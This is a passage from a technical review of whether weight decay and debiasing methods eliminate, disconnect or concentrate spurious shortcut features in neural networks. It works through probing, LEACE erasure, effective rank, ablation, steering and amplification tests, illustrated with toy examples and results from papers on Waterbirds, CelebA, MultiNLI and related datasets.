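$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - \bar z)$$

Here z̄ is the average representation, W rescales, P projects onto the difference between the rescaled averages, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. A shortcut with two values has only one difference between averages, however many neurons carry the shortcut, so deleting one direction removes all linear information about it from the data used to fit the method.

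A small example shows how much can survive LEACE. Let the representation be (c, t), where c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and t is +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the two classes are equally common and t matches c on 95% of images. Erasing t with LEACE then leaves a single number, proportional to c − 0.9t.

| Image | What is left |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.9 |
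| Landbird on water | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | −0.1 |

The average over all images with water is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0. The average over land is also zero, so a linear probe for the background learns nothing. But among waterbirds alone, any cut-off between 0.1 and 1.9 identifies the background perfectly. A nonlinear probe could do so for all the images, because each of the four combinations of bird and background has its own value.

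He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the label and the shortcut are correlated. If a representation has no linear trace of the shortcut overall but still has linear information about the label, then a linear trace of the shortcut must remain within at least one class. They propose a version of LEACE that instead equalises the averages within each class, which can mean deleting two directions rather than one. The table gives AUCs for the X-rays. The first two rows use either a linear probe or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

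| What the probe predicts | Original | After LEACE | After within-class version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all X-rays | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

The second row shows that the representation still contains information about the tube after LEACE, even though the overall score for tubes is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. LEACE also made the linear probe for collapsed lungs much worse, because the direction it deleted was partly the direction of the disease.

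The gap between linear and nonlinear probes was even larger on CelebA, where He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes with four pretrained networks. After LEACE, linear probes had average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, close to chance. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the same representations.

These scores mean that a new network trained on top of the representation could recover the shortcut, though the existing readout may not be able to use all of this information because it is linear. Comparisons with an untrained network and with the raw input matter even more for nonlinear probes than for linear ones, because a powerful enough probe can compute the shortcut itself. Nonlinear probes also don't always find more than linear ones. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with easy and hard features, they were hardly any better at finding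 the hard feature when the network wasn't using it.

### Counting directions with pairs of images

We can't tell whether weight decay has concentrated a shortcut by counting the directions LEACE deletes to remove it, because that number mostly depends on how researchers label the shortcut. It is always one for a shortcut with two values, and at most nine for a border with ten colours.

The concentration view is about how many independent ways the representation changes when the shortcut changes. Suppose a network represents the colour t and texture r of a background separately, and both usually indicate water or land equally well. Deleting the difference between the average representations of water and land backgrounds removes t + r but leaves t − r, so one of the background's two directions remains. A linear probe can then no longer distinguish water from land, but the representation still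 changes when a blue lake turns brown.

To count them all, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same bird pasted onto two backgrounds. They can subtract one representation from the other for each pair and stack the differences into a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how much the representation changes along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is then

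$$\frac{(\sum_i \sigma_i^2)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the squared change, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 85% and three others for 5% each, the effective rank is 1/(0.85² + 3 × 0.05²), or 1.37. Other definitions, such as the exponential of the entropy of the shares or the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the total, can give different numbers for the same data.

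| Shares of the squared change | Effective rank | Entropy version | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.85 and three of 0.05 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 2 |

On the concentration view, heavy weight decay should move a shortcut from something like the first row to something like the second. But the effective rank doesn't depend on the size of the differences. If weight decay made them all a hundred times smaller, the shortcut would be nearly gone but the rank would be the same. The rank could even rise, because what remains of a nearly vanished shortcut may be noise spread over many directions. A useful measure therefore has to include the total size of the change as well as the rank, preferably relative to the change when the bird is swapped and the background stays the same. Comparing the two swaps would also show whether weight decay had concentrated the shortcut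 in particular, since it tends to lower the rank of everything.

The number of directions also depends on whether researchers subtract the average difference before counting, as is common in this kind of analysis. If a grey patch shifts every representation by exactly the same vector, the differences all lie along one direction, and subtracting their average would reduce the count from one to zero.

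Measuring differences between pairs is also safer than examining the main directions of the whole representation, which can miss features that the network uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two strongest directions showed two clusters, separated only by the easy feature. Yet reversing the output for the hard feature took a smaller change along that feature's direction than reversing the output for the easy one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance, so learning order was part of the cause. Many shortcuts are easy and learned early, so they may account for a lot of the variance even in a network that uses the core feature just as much. However, in one experiment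 on images, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

Two shortcuts can also share directions. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, studied UrbanCars, a set of car images in which both the background and a nearby object predict the class. They used written descriptions to find a direction for each shortcut in CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. The cosine of the angle between the two directions was 0.58, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If the two shortcuts were equally strong and varied independently, their combined effective rank would be about 1.5. Deleting one direction would remove only about a third of the other shortcut's squared size.

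Mertia and colleagues think this overlap explains why PRISM, an existing debiasing method, lowered accuracy on the worst group. A linear classifier on the original features reached 38.7% on that measure. After PRISM, a new linear classifier reached 3.2%, or 17.7% if the researchers specified the shortcuts. They suspect that the classifier shifted to relying on whatever was left of the shortcuts. PRISM may also have deleted information about the cars, so overlap probably isn't the whole explanation.

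CLIP's representations of two images with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. This fell to 0.589 when only the background differed and to 0.584 when only the class differed. The background shortcut therefore affected CLIP's representation almost as much as the class did, without any training on UrbanCars.

### Corrupted images of blood cells

The closest published measurement to this kind of count is about image corruption. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight types. They recorded the 512 activations before the readout for 3,421 test images, both clean and with 11 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. They then subtracted each image's clean representation from its corrupted one to get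 the paired differences.

Some networks had only an L2 penalty. Others also had a penalty on differences between images of the same class, but only along the directions that carry information about the classes. These directions make up the *label subspace*, which has at most eight dimensions because there are eight classes.

| Measurement | L2 only | L2 and the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Directions holding 90% of the variance from corruption | 11 | 33 |
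| Effective rank, entropy version | 11.4 | 24.8 |
| Share of that variance in the label subspace | 61% | 16% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 57.9% | 61.0% |

The added penalty spread the effect of corruption over more directions, but the networks handled corrupted images better because less of that effect was in the label subspace. With L2 alone, 61% of the variance due to corruption was in this subspace, which has at most eight of the 512 dimensions, and could interfere with the readout there. The added penalty moved most of this variance outside the subspace, where it did not limit how many directions the variance could occupy.

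Kirti and Zylberberg then tried to remove the corruption. They used separate validation images to find its main directions, deleted those directions from the representations of the corrupted test images, and passed the result to the unchanged readout. In the networks with the added penalty, deleting ten directions raised accuracy from 60.9% to 69.3%, but the gain gradually shrank as they deleted more. In the networks with L2 alone, accuracy fell and kept falling as they deleted more directions.

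How easily a shortcut can be removed may depend more on how much it overlaps with the core feature than on how many directions it occupies. In the toy version of Waterbirds, deleting the colour direction fixes the concentrated network because the network represents the bird in a separate direction. In the blood-cell networks, the corruption occupied fewer directions under L2 alone, but it was harder to remove because it shared those directions with the labels.

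But the experiment provides very little evidence about heavy weight decay. The L2 strength on the blood cells was 0.000001, the lowest value that Kirti and Zylberberg tried and a hundredth of the value they chose for another dataset. They didn't train a network on the blood cells without L2, so we can't attribute the 11 directions to the penalty. Their method also subtracts the average difference and then considers only the 50 strongest directions.

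These corruptions also differ from shortcuts because the networks never saw them in training and they are unrelated to the type of cell. A shortcut predicts the label, so training tends to put it in the label subspace. In Waterbirds, for example, the average representations of waterbirds and landbirds differ partly because their backgrounds differ. The overlap for a shortcut could therefore be even greater than 61%, and a penalty like Kirti and Zylberberg's might not move the shortcut out of the label subspace.

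### Probing for a shortcut as weight decay increases

The MultiNLI sweep by Izmailov and colleagues is still the best evidence on whether heavy weight decay removes a shortcut from the representation. Negation, the shortcut, became easier to decode as λ rose to 3 and much harder to decode only at λ = 10. Even at λ = 10, the score for negation was 32% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, compared with 10% for the label. No setting removed the shortcut while keeping the information needed for the task, which is strong evidence against removal in this network.

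The result is compatible with concentration, since a signal that takes over the strongest directions should be easier for a linear probe to find. But negation could also have become easier to find because the penalty had weakened everything else. Izmailov and colleagues didn't count directions or use nonlinear probes, so some of the negation signal that seems to be missing at λ = 10 may still be there in a form that linear probes miss.

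Their image experiments also test a different kind of regularisation, data augmentation, using a background probe. On Waterbirds, the probe's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for a network trained without augmentation and 91.8% for one trained with Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle in each training image. This difference is within the variation between runs, although Random Erasing had the highest score of any augmentation they tried. They suspect that the rectangle is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, which would encourage the network to use the background.

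No published study seems to have counted a shortcut's directions at different strengths of weight decay. The image pairs would be easy to make for Waterbirds, the CIFAR-10 borders and Ortega's digits, because the researchers added the shortcut to the images in all three.

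## Does the network still use the shortcut? Ablation, steering and restoration

A probe can find the background in a representation even if the network's answers don't depend on it. To test whether they do, researchers change the background signal inside the network and see whether the predictions change. Nobody seems to have done this across a range of weight decay strengths, but researchers have done it with networks debiased in other ways. Their results show that these tests can be informative but can also easily mislead.

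### Deleting and adding a direction

Ablation replaces the representation z with z − (u · z)u, and steering replaces it with z + αu. The readout's score is w · z + b, so ablation changes it by −(w · u)(u · z) and steering changes it by α(w · u). Both changes are zero when the readout's weights are perpendicular to u. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear readout, several other common measures of reliance on a direction are also zero in exactly this case.

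Steering at the last layer therefore measures only w · u, which researchers could compute without running the network. The effect of ablation also depends on how much of u the representations contain. This matters for the toy network with elimination, whose representation is (c, 0, 0) but whose readout weights are still (1, 1, 1). Steering along the colour direction changes its score, although no image ever does. Ablating the same direction correctly has no effect. (Weight decay would eventually shrink the leftover weights, because nothing in the training loss maintains them.)

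### Choosing the direction

The weight vector of a linear probe is an obvious choice for u, but it can be the wrong one. Suppose that two units respond to the background t, which is +1 for water and −1 for forest, and to the lighting n, which varies a lot:

$$z = (t + n,\; n)$$

Changing the background moves z along (1, 0), which is also the direction between the average representations for water and forest. The best linear classifier instead subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the lighting and leaves exactly t, so its weight vector points along (1, −1). The table shows the effect of steering along each direction in two networks with different readouts.

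| Readout weights | Score | Uses the background? | Effect of steering along the difference of means | Effect of steering along the classifier's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | t + 2n | Yes | α | 0 |
| (0, 1) | n | No | 0 | −0.71α |

Judging by the classifier's weights gives the wrong answer in both cases. Ablation fails in the same way, because deleting the classifier's direction from the network that uses the background leaves both units at t/2 + n and the score unchanged at t + 2n.

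Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe a similar case, in which a linear model that ignores a concept appears sensitive to it, by an amount that depends on unrelated variation in the data. They also added artificial shortcuts to real images, so they could compute a shortcut's true direction by comparing each image with and without it. In every convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a classifier trained to detect the shortcut were, although that classifier detected the shortcut better.

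They then fine-tuned networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the chosen direction. One shortcut was a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. Before this fine-tuning, an attribution method placed 62% of VGG16's evidence on the timestamp. This fell to 26% when the penalty used the difference of means, but only to 55% when it used the weights of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier.

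The same problem arises in language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions in three models:

$$u_\kappa \;\propto\; (\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference of means and Σ describes how the representations vary within each class. At small κ the direction is close to a classifier's weights, and as κ grows it turns towards the difference of means. Raising κ has the same effect as increasing the ridge penalty on the probe, which may be why the ridge probes described earlier found directions that networks use.

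For truthfulness, steering along the best probing direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well, though Sadeghi and Becker attribute this mostly to using different texts for probing and steering. The two kinds of direction can also be nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between them of 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion in two language models, but 0.80 for honesty in one of the models, where the two groups of texts overlapped more.

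A difference of means also picks up anything correlated with the shortcut. If the two classes in Waterbirds were equally common and 95% of the backgrounds matched, images with water and images with forest would differ by 2 in t and by 1.8 in the bird feature c, so deleting that difference would also delete much of the bird feature. Using pairs of images that show the same bird on two backgrounds avoids this. Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from 64 such pairs and found that it reduced reliance on the background more than the probes they tried.

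### Two networks with the same reliance

Ablation can also show whether a shortcut is concentrated. For example, two networks' scores might both fall by 2.0 when the background changes from water to forest. Both networks represent the background's colour, texture, brightness and reflections in four perpendicular directions, one for each. In the spread network, each direction accounts for 0.5 of the fall. In the concentrated network, the colour direction accounts for 1.7 and the others for 0.1 each.

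| Directions deleted, strongest first | Change in score that remains, spread | Change in score that remains, concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Two | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Four | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a waterbird adds 0.6 to the score, and the background adds 1.0 if it is water and subtracts 1.0 if it is forest. Both networks then give a waterbird in a forest a score of −0.4, which is wrong. Deleting one direction raises the score to −0.15 in the spread network, which is still wrong, and to +0.45 in the concentrated one, which is correct. Someone who deleted only one direction from the spread network might conclude that it hardly used the background.

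The comparison works only if researchers find the four directions separately, for instance from pairs of images that differ only in colour or only in texture. If they instead deleted the average difference produced by changing the whole background, the average change in score would become zero in both networks, because a linear score depends on only one combination of the four directions.

Each contribution in the example is how far the representation moves along a direction, multiplied by the weight the readout gives that direction. The effective rank from the previous section depends only on the movement. If weight decay mostly changed the readout, it could concentrate a shortcut's effect on the score in one direction without changing the effective rank.

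Real networks may also spread a shortcut over several directions. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* splits a network's activations on image crops into ten "concepts" per class, then finds which concepts a single gradient step adds or removes when it corrects a mistake. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the method flagged an average of 4.3 concepts as shortcuts, though this number would presumably change with the number of concepts used in the split. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points on CelebA, a smaller gain than on Waterbirds. The concepts flagged on CelebA matched gender only loosely.

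### Controls for a heavily regularised network

Weight decay can shrink activations, so the same α may be a small push in one network and a large one in another. If changing the background moves the representation by 10 in a lightly regularised network and by 1 in a heavily regularised one, then α = 5 equals half a background change in the first network and five background changes in the second. It is safer to express α as a multiple of the movement that a real background change produces. A heavy penalty also shrinks the scores, so researchers should compare the effect of changing the background with the effect of changing the bird.

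Sadeghi and Becker scale α by the length of the representation. They also compare directions at an equal side effect, which they measure as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. Otherwise a direction could seem to steer well just because it disrupts the model's predictions in general.

Random directions are a useful check on this, but one is not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering the language model OLMo along a single random direction lowered the target measure by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and by 7.8 points at twice that strength, though the intended direction had much larger effects. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that three random directions sometimes preserved a model's full accuracy and sometimes far less of it, depending on which directions were chosen.

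Heavy regularisation makes random directions a weaker control. A random direction in a representation with 2,048 dimensions contains on average 1/2,048 of the variance, so deleting it does almost nothing in any network. If weight decay has concentrated the variance in ten directions, a fair comparison would use random directions within the subspace they span.

The number of deleted directions also matters. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the practice of deleting a property from a language model's representation and comparing the effect on behaviour with that of deleting random directions. It repeatedly fitted a classifier and deleted the classifier's direction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that delete fewer directions. The table shows how deleting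 part-of-speech information affected word prediction in the language model BERT, which was 94.1% accurate before the deletion.

| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With repeated classifiers, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones, so the fall to 14.6% is not evidence that BERT needs parts of speech. The results from mean projection and LEACE do provide such evidence. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct parts of speech back to the model after each deletion. Accuracy returned to 96.8% after mean projection and LEACE but only to 92.2% after repeated classifiers, which suggests that repeated classifiers had also destroyed other information.

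Deleting a shortcut risks damaging other information, above all the core feature. As *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) points out, projection assumes that every other concept is perpendicular to the deleted direction. That assumption failed in Kirti and Zylberberg's blood-cell networks with L2 alone, where deleting the corruption lowered accuracy. Pahde and colleagues' corrections also lowered accuracy on clean images in one network, a ResNet-18 with the timestamp shortcut. The correction using the difference of means lowered it from 84% to 76%, while raising accuracy on images with the timestamp from 54% to 73%.

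A fall in accuracy after ablation can also be an artefact. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so most images have a positive amount of u even when the shortcut is absent. Setting that amount to zero shifts every score by a similar constant, which may push a whole class over the decision boundary. Replacing it with its average value, z̄ · u, avoids this:

$$z \leftarrow z - \big(u\cdot(z - \bar z)\big)\,u$$

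Retraining the readout on balanced data after the ablation shows whether information about the bird survived. If the original readout fails but a new one succeeds, the ablation disrupted the original readout but did not destroy the core feature. If both fail, the ablation probably removed part of the bird information as well. The original readout is still the right one for measuring reliance on the shortcut, since a new readout is a different classifier.

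The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran each image through a network with and without its original background. At each layer, they replaced the background-aligned part of one version's representation with the same part from the other version. In early layers, this reversed the background's effect on the prediction, but it usually stopped working about 60% of the way through the network because the signal had spread to other locations.

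Wang and Lu also measured how far predictions remained from those for the same image without its background, as a fraction of the original distance. On Waterbirds, averaged over two architectures, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, but the remaining distance only fell from 0.89 to 0.61. A correction chosen separately for each image and applied at an earlier layer reached 93.8% accuracy and a distance of 0.14. Retraining the last layer can therefore produce the right answers while the scores still depend heavily on the background.

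These tests are safest on a frozen network. Fel and colleagues found that further training can rebuild a signal around a deleted direction.

### Shortcuts that the task needs

Deleting some shortcuts harms the task, even if you remove the right direction and train a new readout. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from those that are necessary for it but not sufficient. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant. The word "not" is necessary because you can't tell whether a sentence containing it contradicts another if you ignore the word, but it isn't sufficient because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

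They compared one feature of each kind on MultiNLI. The irrelevant one was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to a quarter of the examples and which usually indicated the "neutral" label. The necessary one was the word overlap between the two sentences. High overlap often means one sentence follows from the other, but "the doctor was paid by the actor" and "the doctor paid the actor" share most of their words and mean different things.

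Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature, either word overlap or exclamation marks, was independent of the label. They then repeatedly deleted directions that predicted the feature, and fitted new linear classifiers, also on balanced data, to what was left. Word overlap became much harder to detect only after about 300 rounds. By then, accuracy had fallen sharply on the hardest group, pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Deleting the directions that predicted exclamation marks did little harm.

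Their explanation is that the network represents word overlap in combination with other features, such as who did what to whom, so deleting the overlap also deletes the combination. Joshi and colleagues don't report a comparison with random deletions, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' results show that hundreds of deletions can do general damage. The exclamation marks are a partial control, since the same procedure did fairly little harm there.

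This affects how to interpret the weight decay sweep on MultiNLI, in which Izmailov and colleagues treated negation as the shortcut. Negation is necessary by Joshi and colleagues' definition, so a good network for that task should neither eliminate nor disconnect it. The persistence of negation under heavy weight decay therefore isn't a fault in itself, but the earlier loss of the information needed to interpret it is.

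### Amplifying what is left

Ablation is most useful on a network that still relies on its shortcut. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, developed a test for networks that no longer seem to. They amplify whatever remains of the shortcut and check whether the original readout starts making the old mistakes. The test has three steps, here for Waterbirds:

1. **Find.** Within each class of bird, average the representations for each background and subtract one average from the other. This gives a separate direction u for each class. To keep information about the bird out of it, Lu and Ji first remove half of any component along the line between the two class averages.
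2. **Gate.** Measure how far apart the two backgrounds are along u, on images not used to find it. Skip the class if the gap is 0.5 standard deviations or less, or if either background has fewer than 20 images.
3. **Amplify.** Increase each test image's distance from its class average μ along u, and pass the result to the original readout:

$$z \leftarrow z + \beta\,\big(u\cdot(z-\mu)\big)\,u$$

Lu and Ji use β = 2, which triples the distance. With β = −1, the formula would be an ablation. Because the formula multiplies an existing signal, it adjusts to the size of a network's activations, which would be useful for comparing networks with different weight decay.

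The test can detect the background signal in the toy network where the background had weakened to (c, 0.4t, 0.4r). This network correctly classifies a waterbird in a forest, with a score of +0.2. If the class average lies midway between the two backgrounds, tripling the background signal lowers the score to 1 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −1.4. In the disconnected network, the same amplification does not change the score.

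Lu and Ji applied the test to ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds, on the CelebA hair-colour task and on SpuCoDogs, in which small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. They compared ordinary training with retraining on balanced groups and with seven other methods:

- GroupDRO, last-layer retraining and JTT, which trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first one got wrong.
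- Four methods from machine unlearning, which aims to make a network forget chosen data. Lu and Ji adapted these to make the background harder to predict within each class.

Linear probes detected the spurious signal about as well after these seven methods as after ordinary training. Within a class of bird, a probe identified the background 85.0% of the time after ordinary training and 84.6% of the time on average after the seven methods. The corresponding figures were 77.6% and 77.4% on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs. This is expected for last-layer retraining, which doesn't change the features.

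The networks responded very differently to amplification. The table gives worst-group accuracy before amplification, with the number of points lost after it in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% (7.3) | 36.7% (22.8) | 33.4% (31.4) |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% (3.0) | 80.6% (2.7) | 77.4% (2.2) |
| GroupDRO | 64.0% (8.7) | 82.6% (23.7) | 85.6% (10.8) |
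| Last-layer retraining | 81.3% (9.2) | 81.7% (24.5) | 86.0% (11.4) |
| JTT | 30.3% (7.1) | 78.5% (26.8) | 83.0% (11.4) |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% (28.2) | 81.8% (35.7) | 70.6% (36.2) |
| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3% (19.9) | 57.2% (32.8) | 55.8% (45.8) |
| Adapted SalUn | 20.6% (12.8) | 82.8% (28.9) | 68.0% (44.4) |
| Adapted SSD | 36.8% (20.1) | 81.1% (47.8) | 64.6% (21.0) |

The contrast is clearest on CelebA. Balanced retraining and the adapted SSD method both had a worst-group accuracy of about 81% before amplification, so the two networks look equally good on that measure alone. Amplification lowered it by 2.7 points for balanced retraining and by 47.8 points for adapted SSD.

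The Waterbirds column is less reliable. Ordinary training gives an accuracy of 11.8%, far below the 60% or more that other researchers get from the same architecture, and accuracy that low cannot fall much further. Lu and Ji therefore also report errors on mismatched images, which rose from 53.2% to 89.1% with ordinary training. For last-layer retraining, the two measures are inconsistent. Errors on mismatched images reportedly rose to 55.4%, so at least one group must have had accuracy below 45%, but the drop in the table implies a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%. It is therefore unclear how well last-layer retraining protects a network on Waterbirds.

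Lu and Ji repeated the amplification with random directions and with directions from shuffled background labels. The average loss was 1.2 points or less, compared with 16.5 to 32.2 points for the real directions. They don't say whether the controls moved the representations as far as the real directions did, and a random direction would probably move them very little. The shuffled labels are a more convincing control because they produce directions along which the representations vary.

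Two other checks show that the losses come partly from overlap between the shortcut and the label. On Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs, amplifying the direction that separates the two classes lowered worst-group accuracy about as much as amplifying the shortcut did, though it hardly increased the errors on mismatched images. When Lu and Ji removed all of the class component from the shortcut direction, instead of half, the average loss on CelebA fell from 32.2 points to 1.9. The shortcut may share a direction with the label, as one would expect after training on biased data, but the test may also be amplifying a difference in hair colour between men and women.

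Amplification is also a severe test. If the class average is computed from images with the same mix of backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set, the average waterbird has a background value of about 0.9 on the toy scale, where water is +1 and land is −1. Tripling the distance from that average moves a waterbird on water from 1 to 1.2, but one on land from −1 to −4.8, far beyond any real background. With β = 0.25 instead of 2, the average loss on CelebA was only 4.2 points. A large loss therefore shows that the readout is still connected to the shortcut, but it doesn't show that the network would fail on ordinary new images.

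Retraining the readout mostly removed the vulnerability. Lu and Ji froze the features of the networks from the adapted NegGrad+ method and fitted a new readout to both the original and the amplified representations. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.4% to 74.8% under amplification and from 70.6% to 79.2% without it. On CelebA, it rose from 46.1% to 71.1% under amplification but fell from 81.8% to 50.6% without it.

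Lu and Ji tested debiasing and unlearning methods, not different strengths of weight decay, so their results don't establish what weight decay does. But they describe a failure that researchers should test for when they vary weight decay. If weight decay weakens a shortcut but leaves it connected to the readout, worst-group accuracy will improve, but the shortcut could return when new data contain a stronger version of it.

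### What each test should show

The table compares a heavily regularised network with a lightly regularised one that relies on a shortcut spread over several directions. It assumes balanced data for the probe, a direction estimated from paired images, and the original readout. No single test distinguishes all four outcomes. For example, ablation can't distinguish elimination from disconnection, and a probe can't distinguish between disconnection, concentration and no change.

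| Outcome | Probe | Effective rank of the shortcut | Ablating its strongest direction | Steering along that direction | Single test most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Close to guessing, even if nonlinear | Not meaningful, because almost no signal is left | No effect | No direction to find, but one borrowed from another network may move the score | Steering, because the readout may respond to a signal that no image produces |
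| Disconnection | Finds the shortcut | About the same | No effect | No effect | Probe, because the readout ignores what the probe finds |
| Concentration | Finds the shortcut, perhaps more easily | Lower | Removes most of the shortcut's effect | Large effect | Effective rank, because fewer directions can look like a weaker shortcut |
| No change | Finds the shortcut | The same | Removes only part of the shortcut's effect | Moves the score | Ablation, because a small effect can look like disconnection |

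## What this means for trusting a regularised model when the data change

Whether a network has eliminated, disconnected or concentrated its shortcut matters most when the shortcut changes. To define such a change, Barsbey and colleagues split the input into a core part x_c and a shortcut part x_s. Among examples with the same label y, the core part keeps its distribution and the shortcut part does not:

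$$p_{\text{new}}(x_c \mid y) = p_{\text{train}}(x_c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(x_s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x_s \mid y)$$

When the data change, the shortcut may disappear, stop predicting the label, reverse or grow stronger. All of these fit the definition, but a network that performs well under one can fail under another.

### Four changes to the shortcut

The table shows scores for a waterbird in the toy version of Waterbirds, where a positive score is correct. It includes the network whose background signal only weakened, to (c, 0.4t, 0.4r).

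| Network | No background | Forest | Forest, twice as strong | Forest colour, water texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Elimination | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Disconnection | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Concentration | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Weakened | +1 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +1 |

Every network still classifies correctly when the background shortcut is removed, so accuracy without the shortcut, the main measure in Truong and Truong's experiments, is a weak test of whether a network relies on it. For example, Ortega's networks trained with SGD and L2 did well without the shortcut but scored only 47% when it was reversed.

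If the background stops predicting the label, half of the waterbirds appear in forest, and the original and concentrated networks get those wrong. If the correlation reverses, both networks get every bird wrong. Testing with random backgrounds can make the problem look less serious than it is. Ortega's networks would score about 73% with a random shortcut, assuming they get nearly every digit right when the shortcut matches the label.

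Even if regularisation makes a network rely less on a shortcut, the network can still fail when the shortcut becomes stronger in new data, for example because a new camera makes backgrounds more vivid. If 95% of the backgrounds still matched the birds, average accuracy would fall by only five points, but the network would misclassify every bird on the wrong background.

The last column shows a risk specific to concentration. When only the colour is misleading, the original network is still right because the texture supports the correct answer. The concentrated network has only the colour to go on, so it fails. (It would be unaffected if only the texture changed.)

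Ordinary validation uses data like the training data, where 95% of backgrounds match the bird. On such data, the eliminated, disconnected and weakened networks all score 100%, while the original and concentrated networks both score 95%. Even this five-point gap exists only because the toy networks represent every bird perfectly.

Unlabelled data from the new setting may not give a reliable estimate of the model's accuracy. One way to estimate accuracy without labels is to measure how often pairs of networks agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this works well when there is no spurious correlation, but that agreement deviates from accuracy when there is one. A likely reason is that networks that rely on the same shortcut make the same mistakes.

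Removing a spurious feature is not always best, and it may even be impossible to tell from the inputs when it is. In simulations, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) compares two predictors that differ only in whether they use such a feature. Two kinds of change produce the same distribution of inputs, but the predictor that uses the feature does better under one kind, while the predictor without it does better under large changes of the other.

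Labelled data from another source can share the shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) studied models that answer questions about a passage of text. Some debiasing methods reduced reliance on a known shortcut but lowered scores on other datasets, while greater reliance sometimes came with large gains on those datasets. Models trained on the other datasets relied on the same shortcuts to a similar extent. The researchers recommend splitting the test data by the shortcut and comparing accuracy on the two parts. They also warn that a method can narrow this gap simply by doing worse on the easier part.

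### Retraining on new data

If a team freezes the earlier layers and fits a new readout on balanced data, all five toy networks can classify every bird correctly. If the new data have the old bias, the disconnected network can start using the background again, as Deng and colleagues' GroupDRO network did. The eliminated network avoids this only while its earlier layers stay frozen, because it can relearn the background from the pixels if the team trains the whole network.

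Concentrating the spurious signal could make a model more likely to relapse into using it. In the toy networks, a readout that gets a background score of 1 from the original representation needs a squared norm of at least 1/2. With the concentrated representation it needs only 1/4, because the colour signal is twice as large. A readout trained with a norm penalty would therefore incur a smaller penalty for using the background.

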